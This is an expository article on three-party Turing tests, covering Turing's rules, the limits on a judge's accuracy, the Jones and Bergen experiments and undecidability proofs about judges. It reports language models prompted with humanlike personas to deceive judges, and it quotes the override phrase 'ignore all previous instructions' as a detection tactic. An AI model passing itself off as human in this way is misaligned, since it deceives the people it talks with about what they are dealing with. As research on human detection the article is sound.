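# Three-party tests of who is human, and what happens when the judge is a machine

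## The three players and what each one wants

The Turing test is a way of telling a machine from a person by conversation alone. In its original form it has three parties. A judge types questions to two unseen witnesses, one human and one machine, and then has to say which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, and much of the argument about it since has been over whether passing would show intelligence. The test can also be used to find out who in a conversation is human, and people have started using programs as judges for that purpose. Whether such a test can still work depends a good deal on what each party is trying to do.

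### Turing's rules

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a party game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex. C knows the two only as X and Y, questions them, and must finish by saying either "X is A and Y is B" or the reverse. The man tries to make C answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help C answer correctly. The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter between two rooms, so that C can't use their voices to tell them apart. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether C would be wrong as often as before.

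That last clause requires the machine to fool the judge as often as a man pretending to be a woman does, which may be less often than if the judge were guessing. How hard that is depends on how good men are at pretending. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 usable runs of the man-woman game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The judges got 16 right, which is statistically no different from guessing, so in that sample at least, matching the men is about as hard as reducing the judge to guessing.

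Turing was unclear about who plays B once the machine replaces A. At first the machine takes A's part, which would leave a woman as B, but some pages later he speaks of "the part of B being taken by a man". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the now-standard reading, in which a judge has to tell a person from a machine. The interrogator is then the judge, and the other two players are the human witness and the machine witness. The judge's accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, which would average 50% with random guessing.

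About the machine's play Turing said little. He assumed that its best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, and he declined to go into the theory of the game. He did see that this includes getting things wrong on purpose. A judge could otherwise unmask the machine with a few sums, so a machine programmed for the game would slip in mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. (He doesn't tell the reader which kind of witness this is.)

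### Two against one

Suppose the judge scores a point for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. The human witness wants to help the judge, so the witness gets the same score. The machine scores a point only when the verdict is wrong. The game therefore has two sides, with the judge and the human against the machine. Turing never put it in these terms, but it follows from the aims he assigned.

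The judge and the human are an odd team because they have no private way of talking. In Turing's party game, the woman can tell the judge that she is the woman and not to listen to the other player, but Turing notes that this won't help her because the man can say the same thing. A machine can likewise copy any claim that is easy for the human to make. If the judge and the human had agreed on a password beforehand, one message would identify the human, but it would then be a test of who knows the password. The human can help by giving answers that are hard for the machine to produce, and the judge's job is to ask for them.

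Turing also discussed versions without the helper. He compared the game without player B to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he described a jury that questions one witness at a time. The witness would sometimes be a real man, because otherwise, Turing said, the jurors could answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking about it (quoted in Shieber 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). The human tries to help the judge only in the three-party game.

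The game works as Turing intended only in the ideal case, where quite a few conditions hold at once.

1. The judge is a competent human being, who knows how people talk and can think of revealing questions. Turing's own standard was modest: he wrote of an "average interrogator", and Temtsin and colleagues note that in 1952 he wanted someone who was not an expert on machines. Expertise of another kind may not help much either. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, report that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students, as invited judges at a Loebner Prize (a yearly contest for conversational programs), got fewer than 56% of their identifications right and didn't notice. Their sample was only nine tests, and the paper is a rebuttal of what Floridi's group had written about the event.
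2. The judge is honest, in that he wants the right verdict and reports the one he believes.
3. The human witness wants the judge to succeed and understands that this is the job.
4. There is one human and one machine, and the judge knows it.
5. The machine plays to pass for human and will lie to do so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a machine that refused to pretend would fall at the question "Are you a machine?"
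6. The machine plays alone, with no line to the judge, to another machine or to a person outside. Turing touched on this when he discussed telepathy, which he took seriously. A telepathic witness would be like a competitor with his ear to the wall, he wrote, and the remedy was a "telepathy-proof room".
7. Typed text is the only channel. Witnesses may boast of their strength or beauty, but the judge can't ask for a demonstration.
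8. The judge chooses the questions while the game runs, and the witnesses have to answer them. The duty to answer is not a formality. Kevin Warwick, who organised tests in 2014, told Live Science that some chatbots had broken down and gone silent, and that no judge who met a silent one had been able to call it a machine.
9. The game runs often enough for luck to wash out. Turing gave no number.

Using a program as the judge violates the condition that the judge be human. It may also compromise the machine's isolation, since the judge can share a maker, training or even code with the machine it is questioning.

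### Why an answer counts as evidence

In a five-minute conversation, a judge sees perhaps a dozen answers. To explain how so few can tell the judge anything about what the witness could do in general, Shieber borrows an idea from theoretical computer science, the interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an ordinary proof, one party writes down an argument and the other checks it. In an interactive proof, a "prover" answers challenges that a "verifier" picks at random, and the verifier accepts a small, known risk of error.

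Shieber's example concerns two large networks of dots and lines. The prover claims that no renaming of the dots turns one into the other. Checking this directly could take the verifier far too long. Instead, she secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles the names of its dots, sends the prover the scrambled copy and asks which network it came from. If the claim is true, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If it is false, the copy could have come from either network and he has to guess, so he answers correctly in all *k* rounds with probability 1/2^*k*, which for ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. The reply "it was the first one" is worthless by itself, and is evidence only because she could have picked either network and he didn't know which.

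In Turing's game, the judge is the verifier, the witness is the prover, and the claim being tested is that the witness has a general capacity to answer sensibly, whatever the question. The judge's questions are a sample of all those he could have asked. Suppose a witness has the capacity if it can handle at least half of the possible question sequences, and the judge passes any witness that handles three quarters of a random sample of *k* sequences. Shieber shows that a witness without the capacity then passes with probability below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for *k* = 100 and about 1 in 10^27 for *k* = 1,000. He offers this as an analogy, not a theorem about real conversations, where nobody samples uniformly. A judge who follows up on earlier answers could in theory do much better than the formula suggests.

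The same reasoning rules out a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which looks up its replies in a table that stores one sensible response for every possible turn of an hour's conversation. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber gives the machine 10^200 bits of storage, more than his generous estimate of the whole universe's capacity, and finds that the table can only cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. This argument requires a judge who is free to ask anything, because a small table is enough against one who keeps to a few known topics.

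A transcript of a successful test proves little to someone who didn't ask the questions, because a judge colluding with the machine's programmers could have kept to subjects they had prepared. Shieber compares this to a rigged product demonstration, which impresses only the audience. So a transcript judge, who reads a finished conversation, has weaker evidence than a live judge, who picks the questions, even when both read the same words.

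A machine with outside connections can fool competent, honest judges without any ability of its own. Shieber gives a six-line program that faces two judges at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. Each judge has a fluent conversation with the other but credits it to the program. Block had described the same trick in chess, where a player takes on two grandmasters by copying each one's moves against the other.

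Shieber was defending the test as a criterion of intelligence, and his argument is less useful for identifying humans. The judge verifies that a witness can talk sensibly about anything. A machine that really has this capacity passes legitimately, leaving the judge with two sensible witnesses and without knowing which is human. To identify the human, the judge needs some difference between how people answer and how the machine does.

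### The most that any judge can do

How far such differences can take a judge has an exact answer. Begin with a single witness, human or machine with equal odds. Let P(x) be the probability that a human gives the answer x and Q(x) the probability that the machine does; x can be one word or a whole conversation. The total variation distance between the two is

d(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is 0 if humans and machine answer with identical frequencies and 1 if they never give the same answer.

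The best a judge can do is to say "human" whenever P(x) is larger than Q(x), and "machine" otherwise. His chance of being right is then ½ · Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, and P and Q each add up to 1, so

best accuracy = ½ + ½ · d(P, Q).

The derivation holds for any kind of judge. A person, a committee and a language model all have the same upper limit on accuracy, and if the distance is zero, none of them can do better than chance.

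If humans answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and the machine answers "yes" 50% of the time, the distance is ½ · (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the best accuracy is 65%. The judge achieves this by calling every "yes" human and every "no" a machine, which is right for 80% of the humans and 50% of the machines.

Suppose the judge now questions both witnesses, knowing that exactly one is human. Half the time their answers differ, and he picks the one who said "yes", which is right in 80% of those cases. The other half of the time their answers match and he has to guess. His overall accuracy is ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.5, or 65% again, so questioning the second witness hasn't improved it.

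Hill suspected as much on other grounds in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, arguing that a human witness who just tells the truth in a detached way is superfluous. The arithmetic supports this for a single yes-or-no question, but not for questions with richer answers. Suppose humans say *a* or *b* equally often, and the machine says *b* or *c* equally often. With one witness, the judge is right 75% of the time, because *a* identifies a human, *c* identifies the machine, and he has to guess only on *b*. With both witnesses, he has to guess only when both say *b*, which happens a quarter of the time, so his accuracy rises to 87.5%. Even a passive human helps here, because either witness's answer can reveal which one is the machine.

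More questions also help. If the witness answers ten questions of the 80/50 kind, each independently of the rest, the best judge should say "human" at seven or more "yes" answers, and he will be right about 85% of the time. P and Q depend on the questions asked, so a good live judge looks for questions that drive them apart, while a transcript judge is limited to the distance that someone else's questions produced.

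The formula assumes that the judge knows both sets of frequencies, which real judges don't, so low accuracy is hard to interpret. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 the average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. In the one-witness version, if a judge is right 70% of the time over many trials, the distance is at least 0.4. A judge who is right 50% of the time may have faced a perfect imitation, or may have asked questions that didn't reveal the difference. A machine that knows how a particular judge decides can also push his accuracy well below the ceiling without behaving more like a human overall.

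### When the human does not help

The ceiling on the judge's accuracy depends on the human's answers as much as on the machine's. In the yes-or-no example, if a third of the human witnesses answer the way the machine does, out of boredom or mischief, the human rate of "yes" drops from 80% to 70%. The best possible judge's accuracy then drops from 65% to 60%, even though the machine hasn't improved.

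Turing's only advice to the human witness was that truthful answers are probably the best strategy. Hill knows of no commentary that discusses the witness's instructions in more detail. He raises practical questions about whether the witness may refuse to answer, dismiss a puzzle as silly, lie or sulk, and whether he can win or lose. Hill argues that if the practice differs from one contest to the next, nobody is conducting a proper test.

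Organisers have sometimes written instructions that work against the human's role. Warwick and Shah, in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, describe the tests they held at Bletchley Park in 2012 and at the Royal Society in London in 2014. They asked the hidden humans merely to be themselves, paid them nothing and gave them no other incentive. They also asked them to keep personal details back, on the ground that these might aid the judge. Aiding the judge is precisely what Turing's player B is for. (The judges, for their part, could answer "unsure", so the forced choice had gone as well.)

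One hidden human at Bletchley Park told the judge that he or she had no name, couldn't recall going to school or working for a living, and had never been to Bletchley Park. The judge decided this was a machine, and Warwick and Shah find that verdict defensible. When Warwick himself was a hidden human, none of his six judges classified him as human. In the conversation he and Shah print, he joked about a television comedy that the judge apparently didn't know.

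Careful instructions make participants less likely to misunderstand their roles, but some still do. Temtsin and colleagues gave every participant a written explanation of the rules and then asked, "What is your role in the game?" The researchers still had to discard eight of their 84 games because of such misunderstandings.

Other humans understand the test but have a different goal. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a language model and then guessed which it had been. The strangers were also players making their own guesses, and nobody was assigned to help anyone else. Temtsin and colleagues note that some players imitated chatbots to mislead their partners. According to AI21 Labs, the company that published the game's results, players recognised a fellow human in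 73% of cases and a bot in 60%, so they mistook a human for a bot about a quarter of the time. The published rates don't show how many of these mistakes were due to successful pretence rather than ordinary error. A human could also have a stronger motive than mischief, such as payment for lending his identity to a machine.

Some humans presumably do want to be recognised as human and fail anyway. Researchers call this the confederate effect, because the Loebner Prize called its hidden humans "confederates". Shah and Henry's *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* traces it to the first contest in 1991, where a hidden human seemed to know too much about Shakespeare to be a person. The paper also examines the 2003 contest, in which nine judges each talked for five minutes with two confederates and eight programs, and marked them on a scale where 1 meant "definitely a machine"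 and 4 "probably a human". The confederates averaged 3.667 and 3.867, both just short of "probably a human".

Both confederates still finished above the best program, Jabberwock, so judges who only had to rank the candidates would have put the humans first. The effect shows up more strongly when judges give absolute marks than it would in Turing's forced choice between two witnesses.

It is also unclear how much the confederates were to blame. Shah and Henry gave transcripts of four of the conversations to 99 children and adults, one transcript each. Judge 2 had marked the male confederate as probably a machine, and 19 of the 31 people who read that conversation agreed, so he seems to have come across badly to most readers as well. Judge 4 had marked the same man as definitely a machine, but only four of 25 readers agreed (one child's reason was that "he knows a lot"), and 19 of the 25 thought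 that the *judge* was a machine. Judge 4 had also rated the program Jabberwock as probably human, while 21 of 24 readers recognised it as a program.

In other cases the witness is more likely to have caused the mistake. The female confederate answered one of the judge's questions by typing "Hello. Who are you?" for the second time, and when the judge asked about her areas of confidence, she replied "Words." Ten of 19 readers took her for a machine. Shah and Henry suggest that boredom, tiredness and the artificial setting make people type in this clipped way.

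In a forced choice, one such witness can decide the result. According to an account of the 2010 contest posted on Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010), the program Suzette got irritated, then angry, then bored with a persistent judge, and was apparently losing. But the human on the other line was "confusing, vague", and the judge voted for Suzette. No other program won a judge's vote that year, and Suzette took the prize.

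## When the judge is human: the three-party experiments of 2025 and 2026

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who worked together at the University of California San Diego, ran three experiments that are probably the closest anyone has come to the ideal case on a large scale. They posted a preprint on the first two in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the full account, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. The judges were people, and they often picked the machine as the human.

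### How the games ran

Each judge had a split screen with two chat windows, one for each witness, and knew that one witness was another participant and the other a machine. The judge wrote first in both windows. After that, everyone could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The machine's replies came with a delay that depended on the length of the messages. The witnesses couldn't see each other's conversations. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which witness was human, how confident they were in that choice, and why they made it.

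The players were 126 psychology students at San Diego, who got course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human witness, and nobody found out between rounds whether a verdict had been right. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge based each verdict on about four answers from each witness.

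The machine was either one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) or ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA was included to check that the judges could recognise a poor imitation.

All the language models got a basic prompt saying that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. It also contained the human players' instructions, recent news and, in the student games, the current psychology courses. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played some games with only this prompt and others with a persona prompt, which added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this character after trying five prompts on seven models in a preliminary study, whereas the human players received no coaching.

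Most of the conditions for the ideal case held. The judges were people, they chose their own questions, and the machine had no link to anyone else. Motivation was the weakest condition, because neither the judge nor the human witness got anything extra for a correct verdict. The witness did have to persuade the judge that he was the human, which helps the judge if the witness makes an effort.

### How often the judges picked the machine

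The table shows the share of games in which the judge mistook the machine for the human, and the judges' accuracy is the remaining share. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's counts on the assumption that the games are independent, since no judge met the same system more than once.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 67–78% |
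| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 50–62% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% | 15–30% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing unless judges picked it as the human significantly less than half the time, and as beating the human witnesses if judges picked it significantly more than half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the humans in both groups (P < 0.001). LLaMa with the persona passed in both groups but beat the humans only on Prolific. Without the persona, both models passed on Prolific and failed with the students, and neither GPT model did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

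This standard for passing is lenient, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The students picked LLaMa with the persona as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is consistent with a true accuracy of about 45% to 64%. Jones and Bergen cite the ELIZA results as evidence that the judges weren't just guessing. Those results show that the judges could detect a crude machine, but a larger sample might still reveal a slight difference between LLaMa and the humans.

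The effect of the persona is much clearer. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 36% of the time without the persona instructions and 73% of the time with them. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that a model needing so much direction hasn't really passed. They argue that every program needs instructions, that a model with none would admit to being an AI, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. The objection also matters little if the aim is to find out who is human, since anyone who wants to fool a judge can write a prompt.

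### What the judges asked

In 61% of games the judge made small talk about things like the witness's day or job, and in 50% the judge asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. (A game could count in more than one category.) In 19% the judge asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12% included questions of knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing had in mind. Of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, 27% concerned the witness's writing style and 23% the flow of the conversation. Many judges said they could just tell.

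Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override a model's prompt. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Questions about the weather and about human experiences did worst. The models' training data includes many descriptions of being in love, for example, so a model can easily answer a question about it well, and a good answer is weak evidence that a human wrote it.

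The judges' most reliable reasons concerned how a witness handled questions (one judge noticed that a witness always asked a question back) or what the witness didn't know. Turing expected a machine to deliberately get some sums wrong. The modern equivalent is to feign ignorance of most subjects, since an ordinary person knows little about them.

The students were better judges than the Prolific workers. They asked more logic and maths questions, but that can't explain much of the gap, because they were also more accurate with every strategy except one. Jones and Bergen suggest that students had more in common with one another and could ask about the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. If so, the witnesses contributed to the students' accuracy. A fellow student who can answer such questions helps the judge, as Turing's player B is supposed to, whether or not he cares about the result.

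### Being wrong more often than a coin

A judge who is right half the time gives no information about which witness is human. The judges who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona were right only 27% of the time, so anyone who knew this could reverse each verdict and be right 73% of the time. The judges therefore did notice a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, but they mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

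We can quantify this with the total variation distance from the previous section. The human can be in the left window or the right, and each arrangement produces its own distribution of conversation pairs. Since reversing the verdicts gives 73% accuracy, the distance between the two distributions must be at least 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. Accuracy of 50% would only show that the distance is at least 0, which is true of any two distributions.

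Adding judges makes the contrast sharper. If nine judges all guess, the majority is right half the time, as a single judge would be. If each of the nine is wrong 73% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 93% of the time. (Real judges share their misconceptions, so their errors wouldn't be independent.)

Reversing a verdict only helps if one knows which kind of machine is playing. The same groups of judges were right 77% of the time against ELIZA, so reversing those verdicts would lower their accuracy to 23%. Over all 1,023 games, the judges picked the human 544 times, or 53%. This figure is close to chance because it combines games against machines the judges usually identified with games against machines they usually mistook for the human.

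According to Jones and Bergen, a machine can seem more human than a real person because the judge compares each witness with his own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and the machine can fit that idea better. They add that some people would also seem more human than others, and that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. ELIZA's successes fit this explanation too. Some judges picked it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

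In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) write of an earlier two-party test by Jones and Bergen that a machine should never do better than 50%, and that if it does, the experiment was not performed correctly. That is true if the judge knows how humans and the machine tend to answer, because the judge can always guess at random. But Turing's rules don't prevent a judge from being mistaken about how they answer. I expect that judges who were repeatedly told they were wrong would stop trusting slang as a sign of a human, but the judges in these experiments were not told.

 

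### More time, more effort, more skill

Four answers per witness give a judge little evidence. With the 80/50 yes-or-no questions of the previous section, the best possible judge of a single witness would be right 75% of the time after four answers and 86% after eleven. Judges got about eleven answers per witness in the third experiment, in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games that always lasted the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the persona prompt.

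The judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59.3%, with a 95% interval of 51–67%), LLaMa with the persona in 84 of 151 (55.6%, 48–63%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (16.8%, 11–26%). The paper describes GPT-5's lead over the humans as marginally significant. Judges on Prolific had picked LLaMa in 65% of the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but the drop could also be chance. They still identified the human in fewer than half of the games against LLaMa.

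A test with no time limit had a very different result. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of 37 judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Rahimov and colleagues credit the unlimited time, but the prompt was different too. It told the model to answer "in formal language" and in no more than two sentences, nearly the opposite of Jones and Bergen's slangy teenager. The players also came from one university and could draw on what they had in common. The experiment shows that people can identify a language model when its prompt does little to make it seem human, which fits the results for GPT-4o.

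Rahimov and colleagues also criticise how Jones and Bergen handled their participants. The same people played both roles and read the instructions for both together. They took no quiz to check their understanding and received no bonus for a correct verdict. The critics see a sign of trouble in the roughly one quarter of judges who chose ELIZA over a person as the human.

Lazy judges can't explain the result with GPT-4.5, however. If every wrong verdict about ELIZA came from a judge who was guessing, then about 47% of the judges were guessing, since guessers are wrong half the time. If the same share guessed when they faced GPT-4.5, the other 53% must have picked it as the human about 93% of the time to produce the overall rate of 73%. Guessing pulls every result towards 50%, so it makes the judges' preference for GPT-4.5 look weaker than it was.

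Lazy human witnesses are a more serious problem, because a bored person who types three words at a time may lose to a chatty machine. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. That standard is easier to meet when those people make little effort, but they tried hard enough to beat ELIZA about three times out of four.

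Rahimov and colleagues ran a version with better incentives. Judges and witnesses had separate roles and instructions, took a short quiz, and each earned 50 cents, plus a 50-cent bonus if the judge was right. In five-minute games with two chat windows, the judges got 22 of 31 verdicts right (71%) against a model with a humanlike persona and 27 of 29 (93%) against the same model without one. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy against the persona could be between about 53% and 84%. The model was also tiny, with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 405 billion for LLaMa-3.1-405B. The experiment didn't test a strong model against players with and without the bonus, which would settle the matter.

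There is less evidence on skill. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at judging. These were ordinary users reporting their own knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about specialists. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback. Jones also runs a public version of the game online and stores the conversations, partly to learn which techniques work.

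An expert trying to expose the machine would presumably start with nonsense and jailbreaks, which few of the ordinary judges tried. The expert might do much better than they did, at least until developers trained their models to respond to such messages as a puzzled person would.

### What a program would learn from these verdicts

Jones and Bergen published anonymised transcripts of all their games, and other researchers have since used them to test programs as judges. Someone could also use them to train a program to judge, and the result would depend on what it learned to predict.

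Even if a program learned to predict the human judges' verdicts perfectly, it would be right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona and 53% of the time over the first two experiments. It could be a good gauge of what people take to be human, but it would be a poor detector, and a developer could use it to find personas that people fall for.

Developers could instead train a program on the true identities, which the experimenters know. The program could then learn to interpret correctly the signs that human judges took as evidence for the wrong identity. If one of these signs is slang, though, the program will also start to flag real 19-year-olds as possible machines, and anyone who wants to get a machine past it can rewrite the persona. Human verdicts also go out of date. Jones and Bergen expect the results of such tests to change quickly as people revise their ideas of what machines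 are like, and a program trained on old verdicts would reflect the old ideas until someone retrained it.

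## Proofs that no program can be a perfect judge

A program trained on the witnesses' true identities would still get some verdicts wrong. Sato and Ikegami (2004), in *Undecidability in the Imitation Game*, concluded that no program could get every verdict right. Chutchev (2010), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, describes a program that identifies every machine, provided it has the right human to help it. Both claims can be true because they assume different things about the human witness.

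All of these proofs treat programs as Turing machines. A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. It has unlimited time and memory, and according to the Church-Turing thesis it can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Each machine has a finite description, so all of them can be put in a numbered list, which makes diagonal arguments possible. Given a list of programs that each produce an endless series of answers, one can write a new series whose first answer differs from program 1's first, whose second differs from program 2's second, and so on. The new series differs from every series on the list, so it can't be on the list itself. Turing used similar reasoning to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out for every program whether it will eventually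 stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to check whether the second program itself would stop, and then did the opposite, making the result wrong.

### What Sato and Ikegami claimed

Sato and Ikegami published one proof in 1999 and another in 2004. Both proofs use Turing's 1952 version of the test, which has one witness and which Temtsin and colleagues call the two-player imitation game. *Sobre el test de Turing* (Flores García, 2017), a mathematics degree thesis at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, sets out both proofs and finds errors in each.

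In rough terms, both proofs assume that the judge and the machine are Turing machines. The judge must eventually stop and announce "machine" or "human", unless the machine falls silent, in which case the judge may run for ever. In the 1999 proof, the judge has to recognise any machine. In the 2004 proof, it has the advantage of being given the program of the one machine it might be facing. The human doesn't get that program and so can't imitate the machine on purpose.

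Flores García also defines a perfect judge as one that reaches the right verdict after finitely many questions whenever it faces a human or a machine that always answers. A judge that is right 99.9% of the time isn't perfect, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

The 1999 proof goes wrong in describing how a perfect judge works. Sato and Ikegami assume that the judge checks whether some Turing machine could have given the witness's latest answer. But for any answer a person can type, there is a program that types the same thing. Such a judge would call everybody a machine after one question, so it fails before the diagonal argument starts. The same problem affects the diagonal argument, which builds a program that is supposed to differ from every program and therefore pass as human. That program is also a Turing machine, so the judge would identify it as one.

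In the 2004 proof, the judge checks whether the particular machine *M* would have given the answer. This test is better but still imperfect, since a human might happen to give the same answer as *M*. Sato and Ikegami then define a program *D*. Given the description of any program, *D* uses the judge's check to test whether that program, given its own description, would reply "I am not the machine". If it would, *D* runs forever. If it wouldn't, *D* gives that reply and stops. Given its own description, *D* therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop.

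Sato and Ikegami proved that no program can decide, for every machine and every conversation, whether the machine would have given the answer in that conversation. Flores García denies that their proof reaches a contradiction. Her objection fails because she treats "if it stops, it doesn't" and "if it doesn't, it does" as alternatives, each harmless by itself, when the proof establishes both and no program can satisfy both.

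Her other objection is the important one. Deciding this for every machine amounts to solving the halting problem, because any program can be altered to print "yes" when it stops, and deciding whether "yes" is its answer then means deciding whether it stops. A judge in a Turing test doesn't have to solve that problem, because the witness has already answered. The 2004 proof therefore rules out only one way of judging.

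### A proof that works

If the judge doesn't know the machine's program, the theorem is easy to prove. As Alexander points out in *A paradox related to the Turing Test*, any finite speech can be scripted in advance. If a judge has correctly announced "human" after a conversation, a program can be written to recite the human's half of it. A judge that always reacts in the same way to the same words will then ask the same questions and wrongly give the same verdict. The same program would fool a human judge who reacted as predictably. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015), in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, make a related point about functions in general: in practice, nobody can determine a function's properties from its behaviour.

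The case where the judge has read the machine's program is harder, because the judge can tailor its questions to that program. Storing a recital in the machine isn't enough, since doing so changes the program and may change the questions. Flores García avoids this problem with a machine that works out its recital during the game.

1. Suppose there is a perfect judge *C*. Given the number *i* of a machine and the conversation so far, *C* either asks another question or announces a verdict.
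2. The machine *M* gets its own number *i* and the program of *C*.
3. *M* goes through all finite strings of symbols and keeps those that could be conversations with *C*. Each question must be the one that *C* would ask at that point, and *C* must reach a verdict at the end and not before.
4. Among these, *M* looks for a conversation that ends in the verdict "human".
5. There must be one. A real person could sit down with *C* after it had received the number *i*, and a perfect *C* would have to recognise that person after finitely many questions.
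6. *M* gives the answers from the conversation it has found. *C* asks the matching questions and announces "human", so *C* isn't perfect.

The argument holds up, though it needs some repairs. Flores García simply gives *M* its own number, and she notes that a wrong number would break the proof. This step is legitimate because a standard theorem of Kleene's shows how to write a program that computes its own description. The search in steps 3 and 4 has a bigger gap. *C* only has to reach a verdict in conversations with *M* or a human, but *M* may test a conversation that neither would ever have. *C* might then run forever, and so would *M*. *M* can avoid this by working on all the candidates in rotation, a few steps at a time, until one ends in "human".

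Only step 5 involves a person, and it requires only one finite conversation. The proof therefore holds whether or not a program could reproduce human thought in general.

The work is an unrefereed degree thesis, so its authority rests on the proof alone. Its wider conclusions are also less well supported than its theorem. Flores García suggests that, if one accepts the Church-Turing thesis, machines and humans can't be told apart at a certain intellectual level. She has shown only that for each judge there is a machine built to fool that judge, and a different judge might catch the same machine at once. The machine is also impractical, because 27 symbols give about 10^143 strings of 100 characters, too many to search. Somebody who wanted to fool a real judge would start from recorded conversations that the judge had accepted.

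The one-witness test still fails when the judge has unlimited time. Alexander considers a judge who listens to an endless monologue, guesses "machine" or "not a machine" after every line, and wins if the guesses are all correct from some point on. Suppose the speaker is a human whose monologue no program could produce. An operator passes on the lines, but whenever the judge's latest guess is "not a machine", the operator holds back the next line and sends "Wait" instead.

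If the judge stuck to "not a machine", he would hear "Wait" forever. A program could produce any finite speech followed by endless "Waits", so a good judge must eventually switch to "machine". The monologue then resumes until he switches back, and he keeps changing his mind forever. He therefore hears every line of the monologue, with some "Waits" mixed in. No program could produce that speech, because deleting the "Waits" would recover the monologue, which no program can produce. A good judge should therefore have settled on "not a machine". This contradiction shows that no judge, however powerful, can judge every possible speaker correctly.

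### Chutchev's judge has a partner

Chutchev keeps all three parties, which are labelled here as *J* for the judge, *H* for the human witness and *M* for the machine witness (his own letters are different). Each question goes to both witnesses, and the judge receives the two answers side by side until it announces whether the human is on the left or the right.

Chutchev treats the judge and the human as a single unit, the "tester" ⟨*J*, *H*⟩. He justifies this by Turing's rule that the human is on the judge's side. The judge can begin by telling the human how to answer, and a loyal human will do as asked. The machine gets the same message, so the instructions aren't a secret between the judge and the human.

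The machine takes the test twice, with the human on the left and then on the right. It fails if, each time, either the judge identifies the human or the machine doesn't answer a question that the human answered. Otherwise it passes, which Chutchev writes as *M* ▷ ⟨*J*, *H*⟩. Passing is fairly easy, since the judge only has to choose wrongly, or never decide, in one of the two arrangements. A tester succeeds against a class of machines if every machine in the class fails.

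In the table, "computable" means that some program would give the same responses.

| Judge | Human | Machines tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Computable | All | A copy of the human passes |
| Computable | Computable | All | Some machine passes while ignoring the questions |
| Computable | Not computable | All | Some tester catches every machine |
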